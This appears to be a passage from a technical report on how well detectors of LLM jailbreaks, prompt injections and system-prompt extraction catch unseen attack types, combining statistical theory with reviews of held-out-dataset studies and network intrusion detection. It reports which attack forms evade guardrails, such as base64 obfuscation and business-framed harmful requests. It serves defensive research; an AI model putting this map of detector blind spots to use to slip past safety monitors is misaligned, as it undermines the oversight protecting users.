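The likelihood ratio for attack i is exp(4xᵢ − 8), which rises with xᵢ, so the best specialist for that attack flags inputs whose measurement i exceeds a threshold. Splitting the 1% false-alarm allowance among ten specialists gives each about 0.1%, which sets the threshold at 3.09. A known attack raises the average of its measurement to 4, so that measurement exceeds the threshold about 82% of the time. Under the spread attack, each measurement exceeds the threshold only 3.4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.966¹⁰, or 29%. The new-axis attack doesn't change anything the specialists measure, so they flag it as often as they flag benign inputs.

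The linear detector adds up the first ten measurements, divides by √10 and flags the input if the result exceeds 2.33. The spread attack moves this result by the full 4, but a known attack moves it by only 1.26. The distance detector flags an input if the sum of its 20 squared measurements exceeds 37.57. It treats every direction alike, so it catches 41% of inputs from any attack with a shift of 4.

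The linear detector understates how well a single detector can do. A flexible model, such as a large enough neural network with enough data, could learn the likelihood ratio for the whole training mixture, which is the average of the ten terms exp(4xᵢ − 8). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding this ratio is the best test against that mixture, so its average detection rate on the known attacks is at least the specialists' 82%. The rate can't be much higher, because the term for the largest measurement usually makes up most of this average. For the same reason, the test would catch only slightly more of the spread attack than the specialists do. It would still catch 1% of the new-axis attack.

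In this example, the choice between ten detectors and one matters much less than whether the single detector is flexible enough. Neither design detects an attack on a measurement that none of the training attacks affected.

A defender could also add specialists for measurements 11 to 20 without having any examples, on the guess that future attacks will resemble past ones but on other axes. With 20 specialists sharing the 1% allowance, the detection rates become 76% for known attacks, 20% for the spread attack and 76% for the new-axis attack. Adding the specialists lowers detection of known attacks by 6 percentage points and raises detection of the new-axis attack by 75. This gain depends on guessing the form of the attack correctly. If an attack lowers a measurement by 4 instead of raising it, the 20 specialists together flag it about 1% of the time, while the distance detector still flags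 it 41% of the time.

### No test is best against every attack

The best tests for two different attacks usually flag different inputs, so one test can't be the best for both. For example, if a measurement follows a standard normal distribution when there is no attack, and the false-alarm rate is set at 1%, the best test for an attack that adds 4 to the measurement flags values above 2.33. This test detects 95% of those attacks but almost none that subtract 4. A two-sided test flags values more than 2.58 from zero and detects 92% of either attack. Covering both attacks therefore lowers the detection rate for the first by only three percentage points. This loss grows with the number of possible attacks, and if nothing limits the attacks, no detector can guarantee useful performance.

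To see why, let φ(x) be the probability that a detector flags input x. The average of φ(x) over benign inputs is the false-alarm rate α, so φ(x) is at most α for some inputs. If an attack uses only those inputs, its detection rate is at most α. A detector that flags 1% of inputs at random has a detection rate of 1% against every attack, so no detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can have a better worst-case guarantee. Real attackers have less freedom because their inputs also have to do harm.

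The distance detector has a different drawback, because it treats all directions equally and so picks up noise from every extra measurement. For the same shift of 4 and a 1% false-alarm rate, its detection rate is 41% with 20 measurements, about 11% with 100 and about 2.5% with 1,000.

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a limit that applies to every test, however clever. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data follow a stated distribution without naming an alternative, which is also an anomaly detector's job. The limit applies to a Gaussian shift, where the benign distribution is a known normal distribution and attacks move its mean, as in the example above. Take any set of mutually perpendicular directions. Let gᵢ be the largest difference between the test's detection rate and its false-alarm rate α for shifts of up to K along direction i. Then

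g₁² + g₂² + … ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1).

The right-hand side is a fixed limit shared by all the directions. With α = 1% and K = 1, the limit is 0.017. A test designed for one direction detects 9.2% of attacks with a shift of 1 in that direction, a gain of 8.2 points over random flagging. At most six perpendicular directions can have a gain of 5 points or more. With 1,000 directions, at least one has a gain of no more than 0.4 points.

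Because the budget grows with exp(K²), the bound limits detection only for subtle attacks, where K is small. At K = 4 the budget is about 88,000, while the squared gains over 20 directions can't exceed 20. The bound therefore doesn't restrict the worked example, and the distance detector's 41% in every direction doesn't contradict it.

Janssen advised finding out which directions a test is most sensitive to and choosing a test that is sensitive to the alternatives that matter. A later paper, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (Janssen, 2003), considers tests designed to do as well as possible in their worst direction. The shift they need to reach a given detection rate grows like d^(1/4), where d is the number of dimensions, so sixteen times as many dimensions require roughly twice the shift.

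### When benign examples are enough

In the worked example the defender knows the benign distribution exactly. Real defenders have to learn it from samples, which raises the question of whether more benign data would eventually produce a good detector of unseen attacks. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this for out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained without any out-of-distribution examples, approaches the lowest error its class of models allows as the training set grows. The average gap between its error and that minimum must stay within a bound that shrinks to zero, and the same bound must hold for every permitted pair of benign and unseen distributions.

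Under the first impossibility result, detection isn't learnable if two conditions hold. Benign and unseen inputs must overlap in at least one permitted pair of distributions, and the class of models must include one rule that makes no errors on that pair's benign inputs and another that makes none on its unseen inputs. For plain attack detection, "pass everything" and "flag everything" meet the second condition. The best verdict in the overlap depends on how common attacks are there, which a detector can't learn from benign samples. The result also assumes that the proportion of attacks is unknown and could take any value.

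A lack of overlap isn't sufficient either. If the permitted pairs include every non-overlapping one, detection still isn't learnable under three conditions:

- For every input, the class contains some rule that flags it.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way.
- There is no finite limit on how many different inputs its rules can accept as benign.

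Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable in this setting with a large enough fully connected neural network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Chatbots meet this condition when prompt length is limited, because there are then finitely many possible prompts. But the number is so large that the result offers little practical reassurance, since an algorithm with no other assumptions would have to learn which prompts are benign more or less one by one.

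Other results show when detection is learnable. If inputs come from a bounded region and only finitely many benign distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. Under this condition, for each benign distribution, the class of candidate rules must contain one that is close to the best both on the benign inputs and on every unseen distribution that could accompany them. Detection is also learnable, with a suitable class of models, when the space of possible inputs is closed and bounded and a gap of known minimum size separates benign from unseen inputs.

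*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to AUC. Ranking inputs instead of setting a threshold removes the dependence on how common attacks are, but impossibility results remain both with and without overlap. The paper concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

Some of this pessimism comes from requiring the same sample size to work for every possible pair of benign and unseen distributions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) let the sample size depend on the benign distribution, and they call learnability under this weaker requirement non-uniform. If a gap of more than τ separates benign from unseen inputs, the detector can accept everything within τ of a benign training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unseen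 attack, and its false-alarm rate falls to zero as the examples fill the benign region. If the benign region has a known maximum diameter, a single sample size works for every pair. They proved similar results without a gap if the two distributions don't overlap and the density of one changes smoothly enough, within limits known in advance.

Without such assumptions, separation alone isn't enough, even by the weaker standard. When attacks make up a fraction α of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every non-overlapping pair. If 1% of inputs are attacks, this limit is 0.99%, barely below the 1% error of a detector that lets every input through.

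A detector can still be useful when a problem is "not learnable" in the sense of these theorems, which means that no algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best possible error. In the worked example, benign inputs overlap with every attack, yet the distance detector catches 41% of attacks. The positive results can require enormous amounts of data. The accept-what-is-nearby detector needs an example near every part of the benign region, and dividing each of 20 measurements into ten intervals makes 10²⁰ cells. Attackers also have a reason to make their inputs look ordinary, which would close the gap between attacks and benign inputs.

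### How false alarms add up

A specialist ensemble that blocks an input when any specialist fires collects the false alarms of all its members. If K detectors each have a false-alarm rate of f and their errors are independent, the chance that none of them flags a benign input is (1 − f)ᴷ. The combined false-alarm rate is therefore

F = 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ.

If false alarms are independent, ten detectors with a false-alarm rate of 1% each have a combined rate of 9.6%. To keep the combined rate at F, each of K detectors must have a rate of 1 − (1 − F)^(1/K), which is about 0.1% for ten detectors and a combined rate of 1%.

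| Detectors | Combined false alarms at 1% each | Rate each may have for a total of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 17 | 15.7% | 0.059% |
| 507 | 99.4% | 0.0020% |

The last two rows correspond to one detector for each leaf of the MLCommons taxonomy and of the much larger taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues. With 507 independent detectors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, the system would block nearly every benign input.

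A specialist's detection rate falls more slowly than its allowed false-alarm rate. In the worked example, a specialist working alone at a 1% false-alarm rate catches 95% of its own attack. If ten specialists share that 1%, each runs at about 0.1% and catches 82%. If 507 share it, each runs at about 0.002% and would still catch about 46%. Such strict thresholds are hard to set accurately. At a rate of 0.1%, a test on 1,000 benign inputs produces one false alarm on average, which is too few to tell 0.1% from 0.2%. At 0.002%, even 50,000 benign inputs produce only one on average.

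Real detectors' errors are rarely independent. Whatever the correlation, the combined false-alarm rate is at least that of the worst single detector and at most the sum of all the rates. For ten detectors at 1% each, the combined rate is 1% if they all flag the same benign inputs and 10% if no two flag the same one. Independent errors give 9.6%, which is close to the upper limit. Suppose that 0.5% of benign inputs, perhaps violent fiction, set off all ten detectors, and that the rest of their errors are independent. Each detector still has a rate of 1%, but the combined rate falls to 5.4%.

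Correlation also reduces the chance that a second detector catches what the first one misses. If ten specialists each flag 10% of an unseen attack independently, together they flag 65% of it. If they all flag the same 10%, the other nine add nothing. An ensemble whose false alarms overlap heavily may therefore add few false alarms but detect little more than one of its members. A defender can only tell by measuring the detection and false alarm rates of the whole system, because the rates of the individual detectors don't determine them.

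### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this point to network security. The base rate b is the share of inputs that are attacks. If D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are genuine:

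P(attack | alarm) = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign inputs. In a million inputs there are 100 attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign inputs. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are genuine. The fallacy is to assume from the detector's error rates that an alarm is probably genuine.

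Axelsson described a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, 66% of alarms are genuine if detection is perfect, and 58% are genuine if the detection rate is a more realistic 70%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are genuine even if detection is perfect. The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Axelsson treated one false alarm for every genuine one as roughly the limit of what an operator would tolerate, and noted that studies of industrial control rooms suggest people lose faith in an alarm system before that point.

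The anomaly detectors in Axelsson's review had published false-alarm rates at least ten times the 0.001% target, while some of the other systems came close to it. Those systems are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. With one attack in 10,000 and 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% for half the alarms to be genuine. At that rate, the ten specialists in the worked example catch about 39% of known attacks instead of 82%. The distance-based anomaly detector loses proportionally more, catching about 6% of attacks of any kind instead of 41%.

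Attacks from unseen classes are even rarer. If they make up one attack in ten, their base rate is one in 100,000. An anomaly detector that detects 41% of them and has a 1% false alarm rate would then raise about 2,400 false alarms for each unseen attack it caught.

The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. A network analyst has to investigate each one, while a chatbot guardrail may refuse to answer, which affects the users whose requests are among the 1% of harmless ones it blocks. Attacks may also be more common than one in 10,000 on some services, in which case a larger share of alarms would be genuine.

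One response is to act on only some alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for systems in which hackers are a small fraction of users. Repeated alarms can be much stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each check flags 90% of attackers and 1% of other users. Each alarm then multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 90. The probability is 0.9% after one alarm, 45% after two and 99% after three. This assumes that errors on the same user are independent, which is optimistic because someone who writes harmless poems about poisons may set off the same detector every day. Waiting also gives a real attacker more attempts, so it is a poor defence when a single success does serious damage.

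## One detector trained on all known attacks

A single detector trained on all known attacks learns whatever differences separate them from the benign inputs in its training data. Some of these differences are properties of the attacks, such as a disguised dangerous request, and can carry over to new categories. Others result from how the data was collected and disappear when an attack comes from another source.

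Mosscap, one of the 18 datasets used in Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), contains 10,000 attempts to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Every attempt comes with the same system prompt (the developer's instructions to the chatbot), which gives the password as "LIGHTHOUSE". A classifier could flag all 10,000 by recognising those instructions, without learning anything about how people extract passwords. Features like this are dataset shortcuts, which predict the right label only because of which datasets are in the training data. They are easiest to learn when a dataset contains only attacks or only benign prompts, because anything that identifies the dataset then also predicts the label. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's results, which merge two of the 18, 11 contain only attacks or only benign prompts.

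Detectors do seem to learn such features. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers on four datasets of malicious prompts and found accuracy between 99.3% and 100%. On cleaned versions of the same datasets, which control for surface patterns, accuracy fell to between 18% and 37%. The classifiers had learned trigger words and typical phrasing and formatting.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found a similar pattern in downloadable detectors. PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, was trained on 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which places them in the output of an AI agent's tools.

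PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a third collection, InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the injections that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. Nine instructions is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on an attack's text helped when the attack arrived in an unfamiliar form. The best detector on both agent benchmarks, Horizon-Labs, was trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and either benchmark. This is moderately good news for single detectors, since a defender often knows what form the inputs will take without knowing the attack.

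### Removing a dataset or a category

The usual way to test a classifier is cross-validation. The researcher splits all the data at random into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and rotates. Every dataset then appears on both sides of the split, so shortcuts work as well in the test as in training. A held-out-dataset test prevents this:

1. Remove one dataset, Dᵢ, from the collection.
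2. Train a detector, f₋ᵢ, on all the others.
3. Run f₋ᵢ on Dᵢ and record how well it does.
4. Put Dᵢ back and repeat with the next dataset.

A held-out-category test follows the same steps, except that the first one removes every example of an attack category, whichever datasets contain it.

If two datasets contain role-play prompts, a detector trained without one of them can still learn role-play from the other. In RouteGuard's test on unfamiliar sources, for example, all 15 categories were still in the training data. If one dataset contains both role-play and encoded prompts, a detector trained without the role-play prompts can still learn that dataset's formatting and its authors' habits from the encoded ones. A real new attack often differs from the training data in both category and source, so either test alone can overstate how well a detector would catch it.

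Accuracy on the removed dataset is the detection rate if the dataset contains only attacks, and 100% minus the false-alarm rate if it contains only benign prompts. AUC can't be calculated on either kind of dataset alone, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds and calculated one AUC.

### Familiar and held-out datasets

Fomin's collection has about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract secrets. The detectors are linear probes, which classify a prompt using a language model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes the text). A probe multiplies each activation at the end of the user's message by a learned weight and adds up the results. A linear rule can be enough because the language model has already done the complicated processing.

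| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, an AUC of 0.912 means that a random benign prompt has an 8.8% chance of scoring above a random attack, a 22-fold increase from 0.4%. Official test sets didn't reveal the problem. They gave an AUC of 0.997 because their prompts come from the same sources as the training data.

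Individual results varied widely around the average. Accuracy on SafeGuard, a mixed set of attacks and benign prompts, was 97.9% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 96.7% when it hadn't. On Jayavibhav, another mixed set, the figures were 94.5% and 69.1%. The probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when they were held out, although both consist of plain harmful requests and any taxonomy would put them together. Results also depended on the language model. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of InjecAgent, while probes on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of it.

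*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a follow-up with 29 datasets, tests five probe designs, some of which read the whole message instead of one position. The simplest design had an AUC of 0.998 in cross-validation. With datasets held out, the five designs had average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on the seven datasets that contain both attacks and benign prompts. The drop looks worse at a threshold that a defender might use. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the simplest probe detected 97.4% of attacks in cross-validation but 38.9% on held-out datasets, even with the threshold reset for each dataset.

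Changing the probe design didn't solve the problem. The five designs' overall accuracies were within five percentage points of each other, while accuracy across held-out datasets had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points. All five designs flagged over 97% of the conversations in one dataset of harmless exchanges with tool-using agents.

The follow-up also suggests that a pooled AUC can overstate the loss. Each round trains a new probe, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may mean the same as 0.4 from another. One design had an average AUC of 0.844 within datasets but a pooled AUC of 0.747. Some of Fomin's drop from 0.996 to 0.912 may therefore come from mismatched scales.

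### Whole categories held out

Fomin also removed entire categories. The table gives accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 for probes on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Category | One dataset held out at a time | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (2 datasets) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injection (3 datasets) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts (5 datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

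Across all the data, removing single datasets lowered the AUC by 8.4 points, and removing whole categories lowered it by a further 2.8. Taken at face value, this means a new source lowers a pooled detector's performance more than a new category does.

I don't think the jailbreak row supports that reading. Fomin's list describes two of the mixed datasets, Jayavibhav and Qualifire, as containing jailbreaks, but neither is in the jailbreak category. If they stayed in the training data, the probe trained on plenty of jailbreaks and the category was not really unseen.

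The harmful requests are probably the better test. AdvBench and HarmBench are similar in the model's activations, so when Fomin removed only one, the probe could still learn from the other. With both removed, it caught fewer than half of the plain harmful requests, although it had trained on thousands of jailbreaks and injections. It may have learned to recognise disguises and hijacked instructions more than dangerous content. Such a detector could catch a poem that asks for a weapon if the poem resembled a known disguise, but it would be unlikely to flag the request for its content.

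More training data from the same category doesn't always help. Detection of LLMail, a set of injections written as emails, rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also removed the other two datasets of indirect injections from the training data.

### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

Shortcuts were certainly available. Fomin trained a second classifier to guess which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the attack detector, against 5.6% for guessing. With features from a sparse autoencoder, it was right 96.6% of the time. (A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, to make them easier to interpret.)

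To find out which features the attack detector relied on, Fomin compared their weights with and without each dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full detector and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after removing dataset i, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

Retention is near 1 if a feature matters about as much whichever dataset is left out, and low if its importance depends heavily on at least one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 did on Gemma-3-27B. These counts are very sensitive to the cut-off below which a feature is called a shortcut. On Llama, the share of shortcuts ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

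Yet deleting all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Measurements show that datasets are easy to tell apart and that detectors do worse on new ones, but the link between the two is still an inference.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap:

| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy, percentage points |
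|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

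The loss of 1.75 points in the second row must come from what the removed directions contain, because removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. These directions seem to help detect attacks as well as identify datasets. Removing them raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. A defender can't delete the signal that identifies the dataset without losing some of the signal that helps detect attacks. Fomin didn't tune these methods exhaustively, so a better version of one of them might still work.

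In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later improved detection slightly by appending a short instruction that asks the language model to classify the user's message, then reading the activations after it. This raised the AUC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points, with gains in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, though they don't claim to have closed the gap. The meaningless class names "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign".

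### Ready-made detectors by category

A defender who downloads a detector instead of training one relies on the training data its makers chose. Fomin compared the probe with four such detectors: Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and ProtectAI's and deepset's prompt-injection detectors. Fomin reports the probe's results at two thresholds, each set to match the false-alarm rate of one of the Meta models.

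| Category | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at 0.4% | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at 3.0% | ProtectAI v2 | deepset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| Indirect injection | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 8.0% | >99.9% |
| Extraction of secrets | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
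| False alarms | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 82.4% |

The deepset detector's near-perfect detection rates mean little, because it also flagged most of the benign prompts. The other three ready-made detectors each have a strength and at least one large blind spot. Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all the plain harmful requests but few attacks of other kinds. ProtectAI's detector caught every extraction attempt but no harmful requests. All four are single trained detectors, so training one model on everything available doesn't by itself give broad coverage.

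The probe performs more evenly at a 3% false-alarm rate, where it beats Llama Guard 3 on everything except harmful requests. But at 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 beats the probe in three of the four categories. The ready-made detectors may have been trained on some of these datasets, so the comparison isn't a held-out test for them.

### Studies with better and worse results

Other researchers have held out types of attack and got very different results. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. When the training and test data were split at random, it detected 98.3% of jailbreaks. When they removed one type of jailbreak from training, it still detected 92% to 100% of that type.

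Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, got a much worse result with a similar small model. Akhi created a synthetic dataset of 5,441 prompts in 16 categories and kept three types of attack out of training: obfuscation (instructions in a code such as base64), payload splitting (an instruction cut into pieces for the model to reassemble) and attacks in other languages. Accuracy was 100% on a random split and 75.5% on the held-out split. Labelling every prompt in that split as malicious would have scored 66.0%.

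| Held-out type | Study | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be a superior model | Hawkins and colleagues | 100% |
| "Sudo mode" (claimed administrator access) | Hawkins and colleagues | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Hawkins and colleagues | 96% |
| Character role-play | Hawkins and colleagues | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Hawkins and colleagues | 92% |
| Payload splitting | Akhi | 88.1% |
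| Other languages | Akhi | 75.0% |
| Obfuscation | Akhi | 18.2% |

The order roughly follows how much each type resembles what stayed in the training data. The first three types are all forms of privilege escalation, so whenever Hawkins and colleagues removed one, the other two remained. They use this to explain the near-perfect results, and they call ethical appeal the most distinct type. A split-up instruction still contains recognisable words, whereas base64 turns them into apparently random characters. Similarity is a plausible explanation for the order, but it is inferred, because neither study measured how similar the types are and checked whether similarity predicts detection.

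Akhi measured the effect of adding examples. With 24 obfuscated and split-up attacks in the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Using more of the original training data or a larger model made no consistent difference. In a further test on new encodings and new ways of splitting, the model caught 96.0% of encoded attacks, up from 23.3%, but it also flagged 90.7% of harmless encoded text, up from 8.0%. None of the benign training prompts were encoded, so the model had learned from the 24 examples that encoding was a near-perfect sign of an attack. ProtectAI's detector, which caught every obfuscated attack in the main test, flagged 88% of the harmless encoded text.

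A high detection rate for a new category can therefore be misleading, because the detector may be flagging every prompt in that format. Researchers can only find out by also testing it on benign prompts in the same format. For example, a few poetic jailbreaks in the training data might lead a detector to block poetry.

### Shared sources, labels and small samples

The two studies also differ in what their training and test data share. Hawkins and colleagues list 1,483 jailbreaks, of which 1,405 come from a single collection that also supplied 13,735 ordinary prompts. Their test holds out a category of jailbreak but still trains on others from the same collection. Any phrasing common to that collection's jailbreaks would therefore have helped the detector recognize every held-out category, though nobody has measured how much.

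Akhi measured the overlap in the random split and found that 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. That makes the perfect score unsurprising, although Akhi didn't rerun the test without the overlapping prompts and says only that they may have contributed. Published attack data can be even more repetitive. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that all the prompts in one released family of jailbreaks contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end.

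Errors in automatic labelling may also have made the jailbreak test easier. Hawkins and colleagues labelled most of their jailbreaks by type with classifiers that were a little over 80% accurate. If a classifier labels a role-play prompt as another type, that prompt stays in training when they hold out role-play, so the detector has already seen some role-play. Wrong labels could also put attacks of types seen in training into the test set. I infer this from their procedure, as they didn't check the effect.

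Some of the numbers are based on very few prompts. Akhi's figure for other languages comes from eight attacks. Hawkins and colleagues had only ten ethical appeals before they added machine-labelled ones, and they don't say how many the final test contained. A difference between 92% and 96% in such a test could easily be chance.

### Almost perfect detection of leakage attacks

The best result comes from AdvGuard, a different kind of detector that Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) present in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. It is designed to detect attackers who send many queries to reconstruct a chatbot's system prompt. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session. Once a group of linked queries is large enough and unusually similar, a neural network classifies the pattern of links. The researchers left each of four attack families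 out of training in turn. On the omitted families, the network detected 99.98% of attacks on average and raised no false alarms.

The network's input covers how similar the queries are and how they connect, but not their content. The four families generate their queries in different ways, but all of them send many variations on one theme, so they probably look much the same to this detector. If so, the removed family was hardly a new class. The test also used ready-made graphs, half of them attacks. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attack queries into streams of ordinary ones, AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of attacks from the same four families, with false-alarm rates of up to 3.4%.

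Measuring the links between queries instead of their wording made new attacks resemble known ones. This result provides little evidence about single prompts, because a poem that works on the first attempt leaves no pattern of queries to classify.

### Guardrails on newly written prompts

At the other extreme, Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Most of the new prompts present a harmful aim as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Because the new set is small, its margin of error is about 8 points, which is too little to explain the 57-point drop.

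The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless and only 10 of the new ones are. Young's other figures make it possible to estimate detection rates on the harmful prompts alone:

| Guardrail | Accuracy: public / new | Estimated detection of harmful prompts: public / new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 90–91% / 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 21–22% / 19–27% |

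Qwen3Guard's drop reflects a real decline in detection, but Llama Guard's 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts, which it nearly always passed. Llama Guard detected about a fifth of the harmful prompts in the public set and a similar share of the new ones.

Young suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts, but says the test can't prove it. The new prompts may be harder, and it's debatable whether some of them are harmful. One is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would answer without hesitation. Part of the gap may therefore come from a different idea of what counts as harmful. It's also unclear whether business framing was an unseen class, since Young didn't have the guardrails' training data.

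### The choice of threshold

A detector can rank new attacks fairly well and still miss most of them because its threshold is wrong for the new data. In Fomin's tests, the threshold with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another. Using 0.5 throughout lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and by less than one on SafeGuard. The drop from 71.1% to 44.6% on harmful requests was also measured at a fixed threshold of 0.5, so the ranking may have worsened less than the detection rate.

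A defender can't choose the best threshold for an attack that nobody has seen, but they can set one on benign traffic from their own system. This fixes the false-alarm rate as long as the traffic stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the Gate AI evaluation, which fixes the threshold at a low false-alarm rate and then holds out datasets to check whether it carries over.

Resetting the threshold wouldn't fix every case. On BIPIA, the held-out probe had an AUC of only 0.655, so no threshold would have worked well. None of these tests use attacks adapted to the detector, so they don't measure how well it would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it.

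## New attacks in network intrusion detection

Since 1998, researchers have tested network intrusion detectors on attacks missing from the training data. Unlike most tests on prompts, these tests include anomaly detectors. A few also compare one detector per attack with one detector for all attacks.

### Signatures and profiles of normal use

Many deployed systems use signatures, which are written descriptions of known attacks. In Snort, a popular open-source system, a rule specifies a protocol, addresses, ports and the content to look for, such as a particular string of bytes. Snort compares the traffic with the rules that apply, and its alarm identifies the rule that matched. A rule set is in effect a specialist ensemble with thousands of handwritten members, any of which can raise the alarm. Each rule has to be narrow to keep the total number of false alarms tolerable, but narrow rules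 can miss attacks that differ from the ones they describe. When Abaimov ran recordings of the three simulated attacks on industrial devices through Snort and a similar system, Zeek, neither detected any of them, though the flood may have been too weak to trigger an alarm.

Anomaly detectors for networks rely on a profile of normal use, such as how many connections a machine usually opens per minute and how much data it sends. Dorothy Denning described a general design of this kind in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that anyone who exploits a weakness in a system has to use the system abnormally. The model kept statistical profiles of users' behaviour, updated them from the system's logs and reported activity that didn't fit, so nobody had to know what the weakness was.

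In the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), a signature describes the attack density q and a profile describes the benign density p. Campos (2026) notes in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that profiles often produce false alarms in complex networks, and that an attack already under way while the system is learning becomes part of the baseline.

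### The DARPA evaluations and the KDD data

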